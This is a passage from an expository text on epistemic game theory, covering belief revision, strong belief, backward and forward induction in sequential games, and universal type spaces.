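This can affect what she does. Suppose she can now lend Bob money, which gains her 1 if he is rational and loses her 3 if he isn't. With the possibility set {2}, she lends. With probabilities, her expected payoff from lending is 2/3 − 1 = −1/3, so she refuses. Before she saw him join, her expected payoff would have been 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

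Ann's threshold beliefs satisfy conjunction both before and after the news, so a failure of conjunction doesn't explain why she loses her belief. Shear and Fitelson prove that a player whose beliefs satisfy conjunction can lose a belief in this way only if her threshold is between about 0.618 (the inverse of the golden ratio) and 1.

Lower thresholds can cause a different problem. With a threshold of 0.6, Ann believes both "not the first state" and "not the second", because each has probability 0.6. If she then learns that it isn't the second, the probability of the first rises to 2/3, so she now believes it is the first. Learning something she already believed has reversed another of her beliefs. Shear and Fitelson show that this can't happen with a threshold above 0.618.

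When a threshold player learns E, any belief she gains follows from E and something she already believed. If X has probability at least t given E, then "E is false or X is true" had probability at least t before she learned E. She therefore already believed that statement, and together with E it implies X. So if a player's beliefs satisfy conjunction and the two methods disagree about her, intersection leaves her with more beliefs.

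### Should Ann keep her belief?

The case for keeping it is that Ann believed the state was the first or the second and has learned that it isn't the first, so she can infer that it is the second. Nothing she has learned contradicts either premise.

Shear and Fitelson reply that news can count against a premise without contradicting it. Bob was certain to join if he was irrational and only 50 percent likely to if he was rational, so his joining is evidence that he is irrational. They also argue that conservative revision runs a greater risk of false belief. Suppose a true belief scores 1 and a false one scores −3. Then a belief is worth having only if its probability is at least 0.75, and keeping one with probability 2/3 has an expected value of −1/3, the same as the loan.

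*Belief Revision from Probability* (Goodman and Salow 2023) gives an example in which keeping the belief looks much worse. Someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. With a threshold of 0.99, you believe that this will take at most seven flips, which has probability 127/128. You then see the coin land tails six times. None of these results contradicts your belief, so under Preservation you must keep it, and therefore believe that the fair coin will land heads on the seventh flip. Goodman and Salow think you should instead believe, after each tails, that heads will come up within the next seven flips.

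In another of their examples, you hold a deck of cards that is 90 percent likely to be normal. Otherwise it is a trick deck with 52 aces of spades. You draw a card and get the ace of spades. That is possible with a normal deck, so if you believed only that the deck was normal, Preservation requires you to keep believing it. But by Bayes' rule, the deck is now about 85 percent likely to be the trick deck.

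A defender of qualitative revision has a good answer to this second example. If you had also asked yourself whether you would draw the ace of spades, you would have believed that you wouldn't, which was about 88 percent likely. The draw then contradicts your beliefs, so Preservation doesn't apply and you can conclude that you have the trick deck. Goodman and Salow accept that finer questions often remove such cases, but they don't think we can always ask them. Before 100 flips of a fair coin, you can reasonably believe that there won't be more than 90 heads. But if you divide the possibilities into exact sequences of heads and tails, they are all equally likely, and on Goodman and Salow's theory you can't rule out any.

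Leitgeb's stability theory lets Ann keep her belief, because {1, 2} is stable before the news and {2} is stable after it. But the probability of her strongest belief falls from 0.8 to 2/3, so her threshold has to fall too. The coin that is flipped until it lands heads is harder for the defender. Goodman and Salow report that a version of the theory with a fixed threshold allows only one substantive belief about the number of flips, which is that there will be just one.

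Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly's theory has different implications for the two cases. In it, a person rules out a state if some other state is sufficiently many times as likely. Ann might rule out states less than 60 percent as likely as the most likely one. The third state is half as likely as the second both before and after Bob joins, so she continues to rule it out. When the coin lands tails, however, the most likely state is eliminated, and an eighth flip is no longer so unlikely by comparison. The drawback is that the theory doesn't require beliefs to be probable. If one state has probability 0.01 and 990 others have 0.001 each, Ann would believe the first is the actual one.

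Philosophers disagree even about principles much weaker than Preservation. One of these, Anticipation, says that if you would lose a belief both on learning that something is true and on learning that it is false, you aren't justified in holding the belief now. Plain threshold belief obeys Anticipation, because your present probability is an average of the two you might have later. Pearson (2025) argues in *Belief revision revised* that Anticipation has counterexamples.

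Much of the dispute about Ann depends on what her possibility set means. If she leaves out the third state because she has excluded it for every purpose, she has no reason to bring it back when Bob joins. If she leaves it out only because she thinks it is unlikely, the coin example seems decisive, and she should drop her belief. So in a game, someone who initially p-believes that a player is rational may stop believing it after a move that a rational player could well have made. Someone who initially believes it with probability one will still believe it after such a move, as long as the move had positive probability.

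### When the news was supposed to be impossible

Suppose Ann was certain that Bob would stay away, but he joins. Applying Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, and her possibility set contains no state in which he joins, so neither rule determines what she should believe now.

In an infinite model, Bayes' rule can fail where intersection still works. Suppose Column picks a point between 0 and 1, and Row considers every point possible and intervals of equal length equally likely. If she learns that he picked either 0.3 or 0.7, intersection leaves her with those two points, but Bayes' rule is undefined because together they had probability 0.

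Game theorists usually deal with surprises by specifying in advance what a player would believe after anything she might learn. A conditional probability system, which Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1955, assigns a probability distribution μ(· | B) to each event B that she might learn, such that

- μ(B | B) = 1;
- if A ⊆ B ⊆ C, then μ(A | C) = μ(A | B) · μ(B | C).

The second condition is Bayes' rule in a form that avoids dividing by zero. If B has positive probability given C, dividing by that probability gives the usual formula. If B has probability 0 given C, both sides are 0 and μ(· | B) can be anything that satisfies the first condition. As Dekel and Siniscalchi explain, a surprised player can revise her beliefs more or less as she likes, but must then follow Bayes' rule until the next surprise.

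For example, when Bob unexpectedly joins, Ann might think it 50 percent likely that he is rational and will work hard, 25 percent likely that he is rational and will shirk, and 25 percent likely that he is irrational and will shirk. She could have chosen other probabilities, but given these, she must consider him 50 percent likely to be rational if she sees him shirk.

### Revision without probabilities

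Bonanno does the same for possibility sets with what he calls belief revision frames. Let f(w, E) be the set of states that a player at state w would consider possible if she learned E. For all events E and F that she might learn, he requires that

1. f(w, E) is not empty;
2. f(w, E) ⊆ E;
3. if P(w) ∩ E is not empty, then f(w, E) = P(w) ∩ E;
4. if E ⊆ F and f(w, F) ∩ E is not empty, then f(w, E) = f(w, F) ∩ E.

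The first two conditions require her revised beliefs to be consistent and to include what she has learned. The third is the intersection rule, and the fourth extends it to beliefs she would form after a surprise. If F would surprise her, but E would be compatible with the beliefs she would form after learning F, then learning E must leave her with those beliefs intersected with E. Two further postulates listed in *Belief Revision I* (2013) express a similar requirement for sentences.

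In a finite model, every conditional probability system μ gives a function that satisfies these conditions. We let f(w, E) be the set of states with positive probability under μ(· | E). The first two conditions follow immediately. For the fourth, suppose E ⊆ F and μ(E | F) is positive. Then μ(x | F) = μ(x | E) μ(E | F) for every state x in E, so x has positive probability given F exactly when it does given E. The third condition is the case of the fourth where F contains every state.

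### Plausibility orderings

We can also get such a function by ranking the states by plausibility. A plausibility ordering is a complete and transitive ranking that allows ties, and a player who learns E considers possible only the most plausible states in E. Bonanno notes that if she might learn any non-empty event, his four conditions guarantee that some plausibility ordering describes her revisions.

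If she can learn only certain events, the conditions no longer guarantee this. Suppose Ann is certain of state d, and the only surprising events she could learn are {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, a}. She would believe a after the first, b after the second and c after the third. None of the three events contains another, so the fourth condition doesn't restrict these beliefs. But no ordering can produce them, because it would have to put a above b, b above c and c above a. The same example works with probabilities if she would give probability 1 to a, b and c respectively.

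When a player might learn any non-empty event in a finite model, a conditional probability system is equivalent to a plausibility ordering with probabilities inside each rank. The top rank contains the states to which she initially gives positive probability. The second rank contains those to which she would give positive probability if she learned that the true state was not in the top rank. We continue in this way until every state has a rank.

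This ranking, together with the probabilities in each rank, determines all her conditional beliefs. Suppose she learns E, and let C contain every state except those in ranks too high to overlap with E. E has positive probability given C, so the second condition on conditional probability systems gives

μ(A | E) = μ(A | C) / μ(E | C)

for any A ⊆ E. She therefore looks at the highest rank that contains a state in E and applies Bayes' rule to the probabilities there.

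The ranks form a lexicographic probability system whose distributions don't overlap. A lexicographic player uses the lower ranks to break ties before anything has happened, but a player with a conditional probability system uses them only after a surprise has ruled out the higher ones.

If we keep only the ranks, we know what a player would be certain of after each piece of news, but not how likely she would consider the remaining possibilities. So if a surprise leaves Row facing Game 1 with both L and R in the highest remaining rank, the ranks again allow B even though the probabilities exclude it.

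### Strong belief

Orderings and conditional probability systems don't specify which beliefs a player should try to keep after a surprise, but strong belief does. In *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2001) say that a player strongly believes a nonempty event E if she is certain of E at the start and after every observation compatible with it. They describe E as her "working hypothesis". Stalnaker independently introduced a similar notion. The definition works equally well with possibility sets.

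Strong belief satisfies the conjunction property, meaning that a player who strongly believes E and strongly believes F also strongly believes "E and F". She is certain of both at the start, so they must be compatible. Any observation compatible with "E and F" is compatible with E and with F, so after it she is still certain of each, and therefore of both together.

But strong belief isn't monotone, which means that a player can strongly believe E without strongly believing something that E implies. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show this with Game 3, played in two steps. Row first decides whether to stay out. If she comes in, Column learns this, and then they each choose opera or football without seeing the other's choice. Three states are enough for the example:

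| State | Row expects Column to choose | Row | Is Row rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | football | stays out | yes |
| 2 | football | comes in and chooses football | no |
| 3 | opera | comes in and chooses opera | yes |

As before, staying out strictly dominates coming in for the football, but coming in for the opera is best for Row if Column also chooses the opera.

Suppose Column finds the first state most plausible, then the second, then the third. He strongly believes the conjunction that Row is rational and expects football. The conjunction is true only in the first state, and her coming in would contradict it, so he doesn't have to keep believing it if she does. But he doesn't strongly believe that she is rational. A rational Row could come in, as she does in the third state, yet if she came in he would conclude that he was in the second state, where she is irrational.

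Battigalli and Siniscalchi say that strong belief violates both monotonicity and conjunction, the principle that believing "E and F" is equivalent to believing E and believing F. Dekel and Siniscalchi point out that only the half of conjunction that goes from believing "E and F" to believing each part fails, and that half is equivalent to monotonicity.

The example uses only a ranking, so the failure does not depend on probabilities. A stronger hypothesis is compatible with fewer observations, so a player who strongly believes it has to keep believing it in fewer situations.

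For the same reason, an extra assumption about what players believe can allow choices that were previously impossible. If Column strongly believes that Row is rational, he must conclude from her coming in that she is going to the opera. If we assume that Row always expects football and remove the third state, a rational Row never comes in. Column can then strongly believe that she is rational and still think, if she does come in, that she is going to the football. Battigalli and Catonini (2024), in *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation under Forward Induction Reasoning*, make the general point that with fewer permitted beliefs, fewer observed moves can be rationalized. Catonini (2020), in *On non-monotonic strategic reasoning*, notes that predictions made with such restrictions can be inconsistent with those made without them.

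### Why it matters how assumptions are bundled

Assuming that Column believes two things separately is equivalent to assuming that he believes their conjunction for ordinary belief in the standard model, but for strong belief the choice between these assumptions can determine what he does. Let R be the event that Row is rational and G the event that she expects football.

| Column strongly believes | If Row comes in, he thinks she is going to |
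|---|---|
| R, and also G | (he can't strongly believe both) |
| "R and G" only | the opera or the football |
| R, and also "R and G" | the opera |
| G, and also "R and G" | the football |

The first combination is impossible because it would require Column to be certain of both R and G if Row came in, and her coming in is compatible with each of them but not with both. In the last two rows, Column starts out certain of both. If Row comes in, he has to give up one of them, and the way we bundled the assumptions determines which. He then chooses opera in the third row and football in the fourth. Catonini calls the choice between two sources of restrictions on beliefs a question of "epistemic priority".

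The same problem arises when we add layers of belief about rationality. In one of Battigalli and Siniscalchi's examples, Player 1 can stop at once and get 3. If she continues, she can get more than 3 only if Player 2, at the end, accepts 0 when he could have had 3. So a rational Player 1 who strongly believes that Player 2 is rational stops at once. If she continues, she may be rational, or she may strongly believe that Player 2 is rational, but not both. Player 2 therefore can't strongly believe each of these two claims separately.

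Battigalli and Siniscalchi avoid the conflict by combining each layer with the ones below it. Player 2 strongly believes that Player 1 is rational. He also strongly believes that she is both rational and strongly believes that he is rational. When she continues, he gives up the second hypothesis and keeps the first. Repeating this for further layers gives what Battigalli calls the best-rationalization principle, on which a player always credits the others with the most sophisticated reasoning consistent with what they have done.

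## Games in which players move in turn

A player who sees a move she was certain would not happen has to explain it before she can choose her own. When all moves are visible, our predictions depend largely on which explanations we allow her, and much less on whether we describe her beliefs with sets or with probabilities. The choice between sets and probabilities matters more when some moves are hidden.

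### A game solved from the end

In an example from Bonanno, two players take turns to stop the game or let it go on. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| Move | Who moves | Payoffs from stopping | If the player goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Player 1 | 1, 0 | Player 2 moves |
| Second | Player 2 | 0, 2 | Player 1 moves again |
| Third | Player 1 | 3, 1 | the game ends with 2, 4 |

At the third move, Player 1 gets 3 by stopping and 2 by going on, so he stops. At the second move, Player 2 therefore gets 2 by stopping and 1 by going on, so she stops. At the first move, Player 1 then gets 1 by stopping and 0 by going on, so he stops immediately, even though both players would do better if neither ever stopped.

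Game theorists call this procedure backward induction. It needs only each player's ranking of the outcomes. If no player is indifferent between two outcomes, it gives a single outcome in every finite game of perfect information, meaning one in which players see all earlier moves.

As Dekel and Siniscalchi note, game theorists long thought it obvious that common knowledge of rationality implied backward induction. The difficulty arises at the second move, because if Player 2 gets to move, Player 1 has already done something that backward induction excludes. Yet the argument predicts Player 1's choice at the third move without taking this into account.

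### What a surprised player may conclude

Bonanno's model of this game has four states:

| State | First move | Second move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Player 1 goes on | Player 2 goes on | Player 1 goes on |
| w2 | Player 1 goes on | Player 2 goes on | Player 1 stops |
| w3 | Player 1 stops | | |
| w4 | Player 1 goes on | Player 2 stops | |

Suppose the actual state is w2. Player 1 is right about everything and gets 3, the most he can get. Player 2 starts out certain of w3, where player 1 stops at once. When he goes on, she revises her belief to w1, where he is irrational and will go on again at the third move, although stopping would give him more. She then expects 4 from going on and 2 from stopping, so she goes on.

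At w3, Player 1 stops because he believes that if he went on, the state would be w4 and he would get 0. Both players are therefore rational at w2 and at w3. Their initial beliefs at w2 lead only to those two states, so rationality is common belief at w2, yet play reaches the third move.

Rationality here is what Bonanno calls material rationality. It applies only to moves that players actually reach, and it takes into account any changes in their beliefs during play.

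Using probabilities doesn't restore backward induction. If Player 2 has a conditional probability system that assigns probability 1 to w3 at the start and probability 1 to w1 after the surprise, she makes the same choice. She doesn't have to be sure that Player 1 is irrational. If she thinks he will go on at the third move with probability r, she expects 1 + 3r from going on, which is more than 2 when r is above 1/3. Player 1 goes on at the first move if he thinks she will go on with probability above 1/3.

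Initial common belief in material rationality excludes only the play in which nobody stops. It still allows Player 2 to stop at the second move, if Player 1 wrongly expected her to go on. Ben-Porath (1997) proved that when players have probabilistic beliefs, common certainty of rationality at the start of a perfect-information game without ties leads to the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure, which deletes weakly dominated strategies once and then strictly dominated strategies repeatedly. In this game the procedure deletes only Player 1's plan to go on twice. In *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information*, Clausing (2004) uses a logic without probabilities and also finds that initial common belief in rationality is not enough for backward induction, even when that belief is true. To derive backward induction, Clausing adds a condition on the players' revised beliefs.

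### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome. Each state in his model specifies every player's whole strategy, including what the player would do at moves that play never reaches. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) describes the model as giving each player a partition, which divides the states into cells. A player knows her own strategy and which cell contains the actual state.

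In Aumann's sense, a player is rational at a move if there is no other strategy that she knows would give her more from that move on. Substantive rationality requires this at all of her moves, whether or not play reaches them. In the three-move game, suppose it is common knowledge that both players are substantively rational:

1. Player 1 knows that he would get more at the third move by stopping, so his strategy must be to stop there. This is true at every state that common knowledge allows.
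2. Player 2 therefore knows that from the second move on, she would get 1 by going on and 2 by stopping. Her strategy must be to stop.
3. Player 1 knows this, so he stops at the first move.

The proof uses only cells and rankings, and it does not require Player 2 to revise her beliefs. Its second step relies on what she knows at the start about Player 1's third move, when she also knows that play will not reach it.

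### The dispute with Stalnaker

Stalnaker (1998) objects in *Belief revision in games* that whether a choice is rational depends on how players would revise their beliefs, as well as on what they believe. The disagreement is easier to see in a different three-move game, where stopping gives both players 2 at the first move, 1 at the second and 0 at the third. If nobody stops, both get 3, so by backward induction nobody stops.

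Suppose both players know that Player 1 will stop at the first move. He stops because he knows that Player 2 would stop if he continued. She would stop because she would see his continuing as a mistake and expect him to make another by stopping at the third move, although he would in fact continue there.

On Aumann's account, Player 2's plan to stop at the second move is not rational, because she knows that Player 1's strategy is to go on at the third move, which would give her a payoff of 3. Stalnaker counts the plan as rational because, by the time Player 2 had to choose, she would no longer believe this about Player 1.

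Aumann and Stalnaker stated their opposing results at a conference round table in 1998. *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, by Halpern, shows that both results are correct because the two read "if the players were to reach this move" differently. Halpern's model picks out, for each state and each move, the closest state at which play reaches that move. Stalnaker judges Player 2's rationality by what she believes at that closest state, while Aumann judges it by what she knows at the actual state. Backward induction follows on both readings if, at the closest state, she considers possible only continuations that she already considered possible at the actual state.

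That condition is hard to defend as part of rationality, because it requires Player 2 to learn nothing about Player 1's later behaviour from a move she was sure he would not make. Binmore had argued in 1987 that rational players would not necessarily follow backward induction after a deviation from its path. Aumann's theorem doesn't refute this, because it concerns players for whom no such deviation occurs and assumes what they would think if one did.

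### Samet's comparison of three kinds of rationality

Aumann's theorem is about knowledge, and Dov Samet asked whether belief would do. In *Common Belief of Rationality in Games of Perfect Information* (2013), Samet compares three standards. A player is rational at a move

- by knowledge, if there is no other strategy that she knows would give her more from that move on;
- by belief, if there is no other strategy that she believes would give her more;
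- by expectation, if no other strategy has a higher expected payoff from that move on.

Rationality by expectation implies rationality by belief, for the same reason that a player who maximizes expected payoff never breaks the weak rule. Rationality by belief implies rationality by knowledge, because a player who knows that another strategy is better also believes that it is.

Neither implication holds in reverse. In Bonanno's game, suppose Player 2 plans to go on at the second move and gives probability 0.2 to Player 1's going on at the third. Her expected payoff from going on is 1.6, and stopping would give her 2, so she isn't rational by expectation. But she isn't certain that stopping is better, so she is rational by belief. Now suppose she still plans to go on but is wrongly certain that Player 1 would stop at the third move. She believes that stopping is better for her but doesn't know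 it, because the belief is false, so she is rational by knowledge but not by belief.

Samet proves that common belief in substantive rationality, defined in terms of belief, implies backward induction. The proof follows the same three steps, with "believes" in place of "knows". At every state reachable from the actual one, Player 1 plans to stop at the third move, so Player 2 plans to stop at the second, and Player 1 stops at the first. Each player is certain of her own strategy, so what is true of her strategy at the states she considers possible is also true of her actual strategy.

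This theorem is stated without probabilities, but it also covers players who maximize expected payoff. Rationality by expectation implies rationality by belief, and players believe what follows from their beliefs, so common belief in rationality by expectation implies common belief in rationality by belief. Common belief in rationality by knowledge would be too weak, because Player 2 could then believe that stopping was better without knowing it, and go on.

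Bonanno's w2 doesn't contradict the theorem, because rationality there is only material. To apply Samet's standard, we have to say what Player 1 would do at the third move in w3. If he would go on, he is substantively irrational there, and Player 2 believes that he is. If he would stop, she initially believes that stopping at the second move is better for her, so she is irrational to go on. Either way, there is no common belief in substantive rationality at w2.

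### Where truth matters

With material rationality, it does matter whether beliefs are true. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) studies games that Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Players take turns to stop or go on, and each would rather stop now than have the other stop at the next move. Aumann proves that common knowledge of material rationality is enough to make the first player stop at once. The theorem covers any game with the same ranking of outcomes, so it applies to Bonanno's game, which has the same ranking as the three-move version.

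The proof is based on the latest move that play reaches at any state consistent with common knowledge of rationality. If that were the third move, then at a state where play reached it, Player 2 would have continued while knowing that Player 1 would stop next. This would have been irrational, because she would have known that stopping gave her 2 instead of 1. If it were the second move, Player 1 would have been irrational too, because he would have continued while knowing that Player 2 would stop next. So play never gets past the first move.

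This argument doesn't need a theory of surprise, because what a player knows is true and no move she sees can contradict it. She only has to drop the states that the move rules out. Another example from Aumann shows why she must do so. Suppose Player 2 can't initially tell two states apart and plans to go on in both. In one, Player 1 goes on and then stops. In the other, he stops at once but would have gone on at the third move. At the start, she doesn't know that stopping is better for her. Once he goes on, she can exclude the second state, so she knows that it is. If we judged her by what she knew at the start, she would count as materially rational, and play could reach the third move.

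According to Aumann, the theorem also holds if players maximize expected utility, provided that "knowledge" still means absolute certainty rather than probability-one belief, which can be false. At Bonanno's w2, for example, player 2 can give w3 probability 1 and be wrong. So the prediction in this game depends on whether players have knowledge or only belief, and not on whether sets or probabilities represent their beliefs.

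Outside the centipede games, even common knowledge of material rationality can fail to produce backward induction. In the game where both players get 3 if nobody stops, Player 1 can stop at once because he knows Player 2 would stop next. Neither player has a false belief about what happens, and Player 2 never gets a move at which she could be materially irrational.

### Belief in future rationality

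Another approach lets players be surprised but restricts how they can explain the surprise. Under common belief in future rationality, a condition due to Andrés Perea, players believe at every point in the game that the others will choose rationally from then on, that the others believe this too, and so on. They may think that earlier moves were mistakes.

In Bonanno's game, Player 2 may decide that Player 1 went on by accident, but she must still expect him to stop at the third move. She therefore stops at the second, and he stops at the first because he expects this. The same reasoning works backwards through any game of perfect information without ties. At each move the player is certain what would follow each of her choices, so she only has to compare two outcomes at a time. Perea states the condition with conditional probabilities, but this argument works without them.

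Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and Jonathan Zvesper reach a similar result with plausibility orderings in *Keep "Hoping" for Rationality* (2009). They treat each move as a public announcement that play has reached a certain point, after which everyone drops the states that are inconsistent with reaching it. They call a belief stable if it survives every such announcement during play. Their condition for backward induction is that players are rational and commonly know that they have a stable belief in each other's rationality.

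Player 2 might see Player 1 do something irrational and still have to believe that he is rational, which may seem contradictory. Baltag, Smets and Zvesper avoid the contradiction by defining rationality only in terms of the choices a player still has to make, so someone who has just made a mistake can be rational from then on. In their model, players can also start with no fixed view of what will happen later in the game, which answers part of Stalnaker's objection.

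Perea (2004), in *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction*, assumes that players always believe each opponent is carrying out an optimal strategy. When a move surprises them, they may revise their beliefs about the opponent's preferences instead, but as little as possible. Player 2 might conclude, for example, that Player 1 would rather have her stop at the second move than stop at the first himself. That would explain why he went on, and it gives her no reason to change her mind about his preferences at the third move.

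All of these conditions assume that the cause of the first move does not affect the third. This is plausible if Player 1's hand slipped, but less plausible if he misunderstood the game. If Player 2 thinks a misunderstanding would make him go on again, she will go on herself even if she gives that explanation only a little more than a one-third chance.

### Forward induction

Player 2 might instead assume that Player 1 went on for a good reason. Going on makes sense for him if he expects her to go on too, since he can then stop at the third move and get 3. This kind of reasoning, which treats an unexpected move as a deliberate choice, is called forward induction.

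Battigalli and Siniscalchi formalize it using strong belief, which a player keeps as long as it is compatible with the moves she has seen. In Bonanno's game, a Player 2 who strongly believes that Player 1 is rational still believes it after he goes on. She expects him to stop at the third move, so she stops at the second. If he is certain of this, he stops at the first. This is again the backward-induction outcome, although she explains his going on very differently.

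A longer version of the game shows how the layers work. In it, if Player 1 goes on at the third move, Player 2 gets a fourth move, where stopping gives (2, 4) and going on gives (5, 3).

1. A rational Player 2 stops at the fourth move.
2. A rational Player 1 who strongly believes that she is rational doesn't go on at the third.
3. A rational Player 2 who strongly believes all this about him stops at the second.
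4. A rational Player 1 who strongly believes all this about her stops at the first.

If he goes on anyway, she can no longer believe that he has reasoned through all four steps. She instead attributes to him the most sophisticated reasoning that fits his move, which is the second step. She still expects him to stop at the third move, so she stops at the second. Battigalli and Siniscalchi acknowledge that this assumes a lot about how players revise their beliefs.

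They prove that common strong belief in rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in every finite game of perfect information without ties, provided that the model contains all possible conditional beliefs. But the players' plans can differ from the backward-induction plans. In a game taken from Philip Reny, the payoffs to Players 1 and 2 from stopping at the first, second, third and fourth moves are (3, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 3), and if nobody stops they are (4, 0). By backward induction, each player would stop at every move. Under forward induction, Player 2 reasons that if Player 1 has given up 3, he can't be planning to stop at the third move for 2, so he must be hoping for 4. She would therefore go on at the second move, intending to stop at the fourth and get 3. Player 1 still stops at once, because going on would give him at most 2.

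When some moves are hidden, forward induction can change the outcome too. In the two-step version of Game 3, if Column strongly believes that Row is rational, he expects her to go to the opera once she comes in. If Row is certain that he reasons this way, she comes in. But if Column believes only in her future rationality, he may think that coming in was a mistake and that she is now rationally going to the football. He then goes to the football, and Row stays out if she expects this.

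### Strong belief without probabilities

Battigalli and Siniscalchi use conditional probability systems and expected payoffs, which raises the question of whether the theorem about backward induction needs them. If players have only plausibility orderings and follow the weak rule at each move, common strong belief in rationality leads to repeated deletion of strategies. A strategy is deleted if it and some of the others' remaining strategies allow play to reach a point in the game where another strategy does better against all of those remaining strategies.

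When this procedure stops, only one outcome can be left in a game of perfect information without ties. If there were more, there would be a last point on the remaining paths where a player still had two moves open to her. Each would lead to a single outcome, and since she isn't indifferent between them, the procedure would have deleted the strategies that lead to the worse one. Jing Chen and Silvio Micali proved in 2013 that the order of such deletions doesn't affect the outcome. One possible order is to work backwards from the end of the game, so the outcome is the same as in backward induction.

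In games of perfect information without ties, then, none of these conditions needs probabilities to yield the backward-induction outcome:

| Condition | Beliefs in the original theorem | What Player 2 thinks if Player 1 goes on in Bonanno's game |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge of substantive rationality | Partitions | Irrelevant, since only her initial knowledge counts |
| Common belief in substantive rationality | Belief without probabilities | Irrelevant, since only her initial beliefs count |
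| Common belief in future rationality | Conditional probabilities | He may have made a mistake, but he will stop next time |
| Common knowledge of stable belief in rationality | Plausibility orderings | He may have made a mistake, but he will stop next time |
| Common strong belief in rationality | Conditional probabilities | He expected her to go on, and he will stop next time |

### Can one ordering describe all the permitted beliefs?

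Each player's revisions can follow a plausibility ordering, but a theorist might also want a single ordering that describes every way of revising beliefs that a condition permits. In *Plausibility Orderings in Dynamic Games* (2014), Perea shows that such an ordering always exists for common strong belief in rationality, but that in some games none exists for common belief in future rationality.

Game 3 shows why the two differ. Under common strong belief in rationality, Column ranks Row's strategies by how long they survive deletion, with coming in for the opera first, staying out second, and coming in for the football last. If Row comes in, the most plausible remaining explanation is that she is going to the opera, and the condition permits no other.

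Under common belief in future rationality, Column may at first expect Row either to stay out or to come in for the opera, so a single ordering would have to put both at the top. Once she came in, only the opera would remain at the top, and the ordering would exclude football. But the condition permits Column to expect football, since he may think she came in by mistake. An ordering can describe each permitted way of revising his beliefs, but no single ordering can describe everything he may believe. The same problem would arise with probabilities, because the condition allows Column to treat a move as a mistake even if it was compatible with Row's rationality.

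### Hidden moves and odds

In Game 3, forward induction leaves only one explanation for Row's coming in, so Column's response never depends on fine judgements of probability. Such judgements can matter when several explanations survive and one of his options is a compromise between them. In Game 4, Row can stay out, which gives each player 1, or come in by choosing T or M. Column sees that she has come in but not whether she chose T or M.

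Game 4, after Row comes in

| | L | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| M | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 2, 1 |

Row wants to come in only if Column will choose the safe option, S. Suppose Column maximizes expected payoff and thinks T has probability r. He expects 3r from L, 3(1 − r) from R and 1 from S. Either L or R always gives him at least 1.5, so he never chooses S, however he revises his beliefs when Row comes in. If Row believes that Column maximizes expected payoff, she stays out.

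Under the weak rule, Column may choose S if he considers both T and M possible, because neither L nor R is better than S in both cases. Row can then come in, expecting S. Neither strong belief in her rationality nor belief in her future rationality lets Column rule out T or M, because coming in is rational for her if she expects S, and she is then indifferent between the two. Column could still choose S even if the players' beliefs were true, as long as he didn't know whether Row chose T or M.

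If Column could see Row's choice, he would answer T with L and M with R, and his ranking of the outcomes would be enough to exclude S. Probabilities matter here because Column can't see Row's move and S is a compromise. As in Game 1, excluding S also requires cardinal payoffs. If Row knows only Column's ranking, she can believe he is cautious enough to prefer a sure 1 to an even chance of 3, and so can come in after all.

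Theorists have extended backward induction to games like this one. *An epistemic characterization of generalized backward induction* (Bonanno, 2013) relates one such extension to earlier proposals by Antonio Penta and Perea. Bonanno describes the beliefs players hold when they choose, so he doesn't have to specify how they would have revised their beliefs in situations that never arise. Bonanno (2014) assumes that players always believe in each other's present and future rationality. In the three-move game, this still means that if Player 2 gets to move, she expects Player 1 to stop at the third move.

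## Whether one model can contain every possible belief

In the two-step version of Game 3, after Row comes in, Column can still believe that she is rational only if the model contains a state where she expects opera. A theorist who leaves that state out can change the prediction without changing any assumption about rationality.

Meier (2006) points out in *Finitely Additive Beliefs and Universal Type Spaces* that a player who tries to rationalize an opponent's move needs a model containing the beliefs that would explain it. Battigalli and Siniscalchi's theorem about common strong belief in rationality assumes such a model, as does the derivation of iterated admissibility from layers of assumption.

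In Game 3 we could add the missing state. But if we choose which beliefs to add game by game, we may be choosing the prediction too. One model that contains every possible belief would be better. Theorists usually assume that the players understand the model itself. Fukuda mentions that they have also used such a model to justify this assumption informally, because its states already describe all the differences in what players might believe.

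Containing every possible belief can mean two things. A model is universal if every other model with the same players and the same basic facts, such as strategies or payoffs, can be mapped into it in exactly one way that preserves those facts and all the players' beliefs. A model is complete if, for every belief a player could have about the other player's states, it contains a state where she has that belief.

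### Universal models for probabilities

A player's type generates a hierarchy of beliefs. The first layer contains her probabilities for the basic facts, the second contains her probabilities for combinations of those facts and the other players' beliefs about them, and so on. A natural way to build a universal model is to collect all the coherent hierarchies. A hierarchy is coherent if its layers agree with each other and players in it are certain of their own beliefs and of everyone's coherence.

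For this to work, each hierarchy must determine a single probability distribution over the whole model. Its layers give a probability to every event that involves finitely many of them, but the distribution must also cover events that involve infinitely many. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that such a distribution exists if the set of basic facts is compact and all the functions involved are continuous. In 1993, Brandenburger and Dekel replaced compactness with a weaker condition that any finite or countable set of facts can satisfy.

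Heifetz and Samet (1996), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, showed that a universal model exists without any such conditions. They had found that, without them, some coherent hierarchies don't correspond to any countably additive distribution, so they built the universal model from only the hierarchies that occur at some state of some model. Each of these hierarchies can take its distribution from a model where it occurs. If it occurs in several models, their distributions assign the same probabilities to all events that involve finitely many layers, and therefore, by countable additivity, to all other events.

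Battigalli and Siniscalchi's work on strong belief relies on conditional probability systems. They constructed a universal model for these systems under topological assumptions, and *The Topology-Free Construction of the Universal Type Structure for Conditional Probability Systems* (2017) constructs one without those assumptions.

### Why knowledge has no universal model

Suppose Ann's and Bob's computers exchange messages, and the exchange may stop after any number of messages or go on forever. Ann considers every finite number possible. Does she also think it might go on forever?

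If a player has probabilities, her beliefs about finite numbers of messages determine how likely she thinks it is that the exchange ever stops. This is because the probability that it has stopped by the nth message approaches the probability that it stops at all as n grows. If she has a possibility set instead, she can be unsure for every n whether the exchange stops by the nth message, whether or not her set includes its going on forever. Two possibility sets can therefore agree about every finite number and still differ about whether the exchange ever stops.

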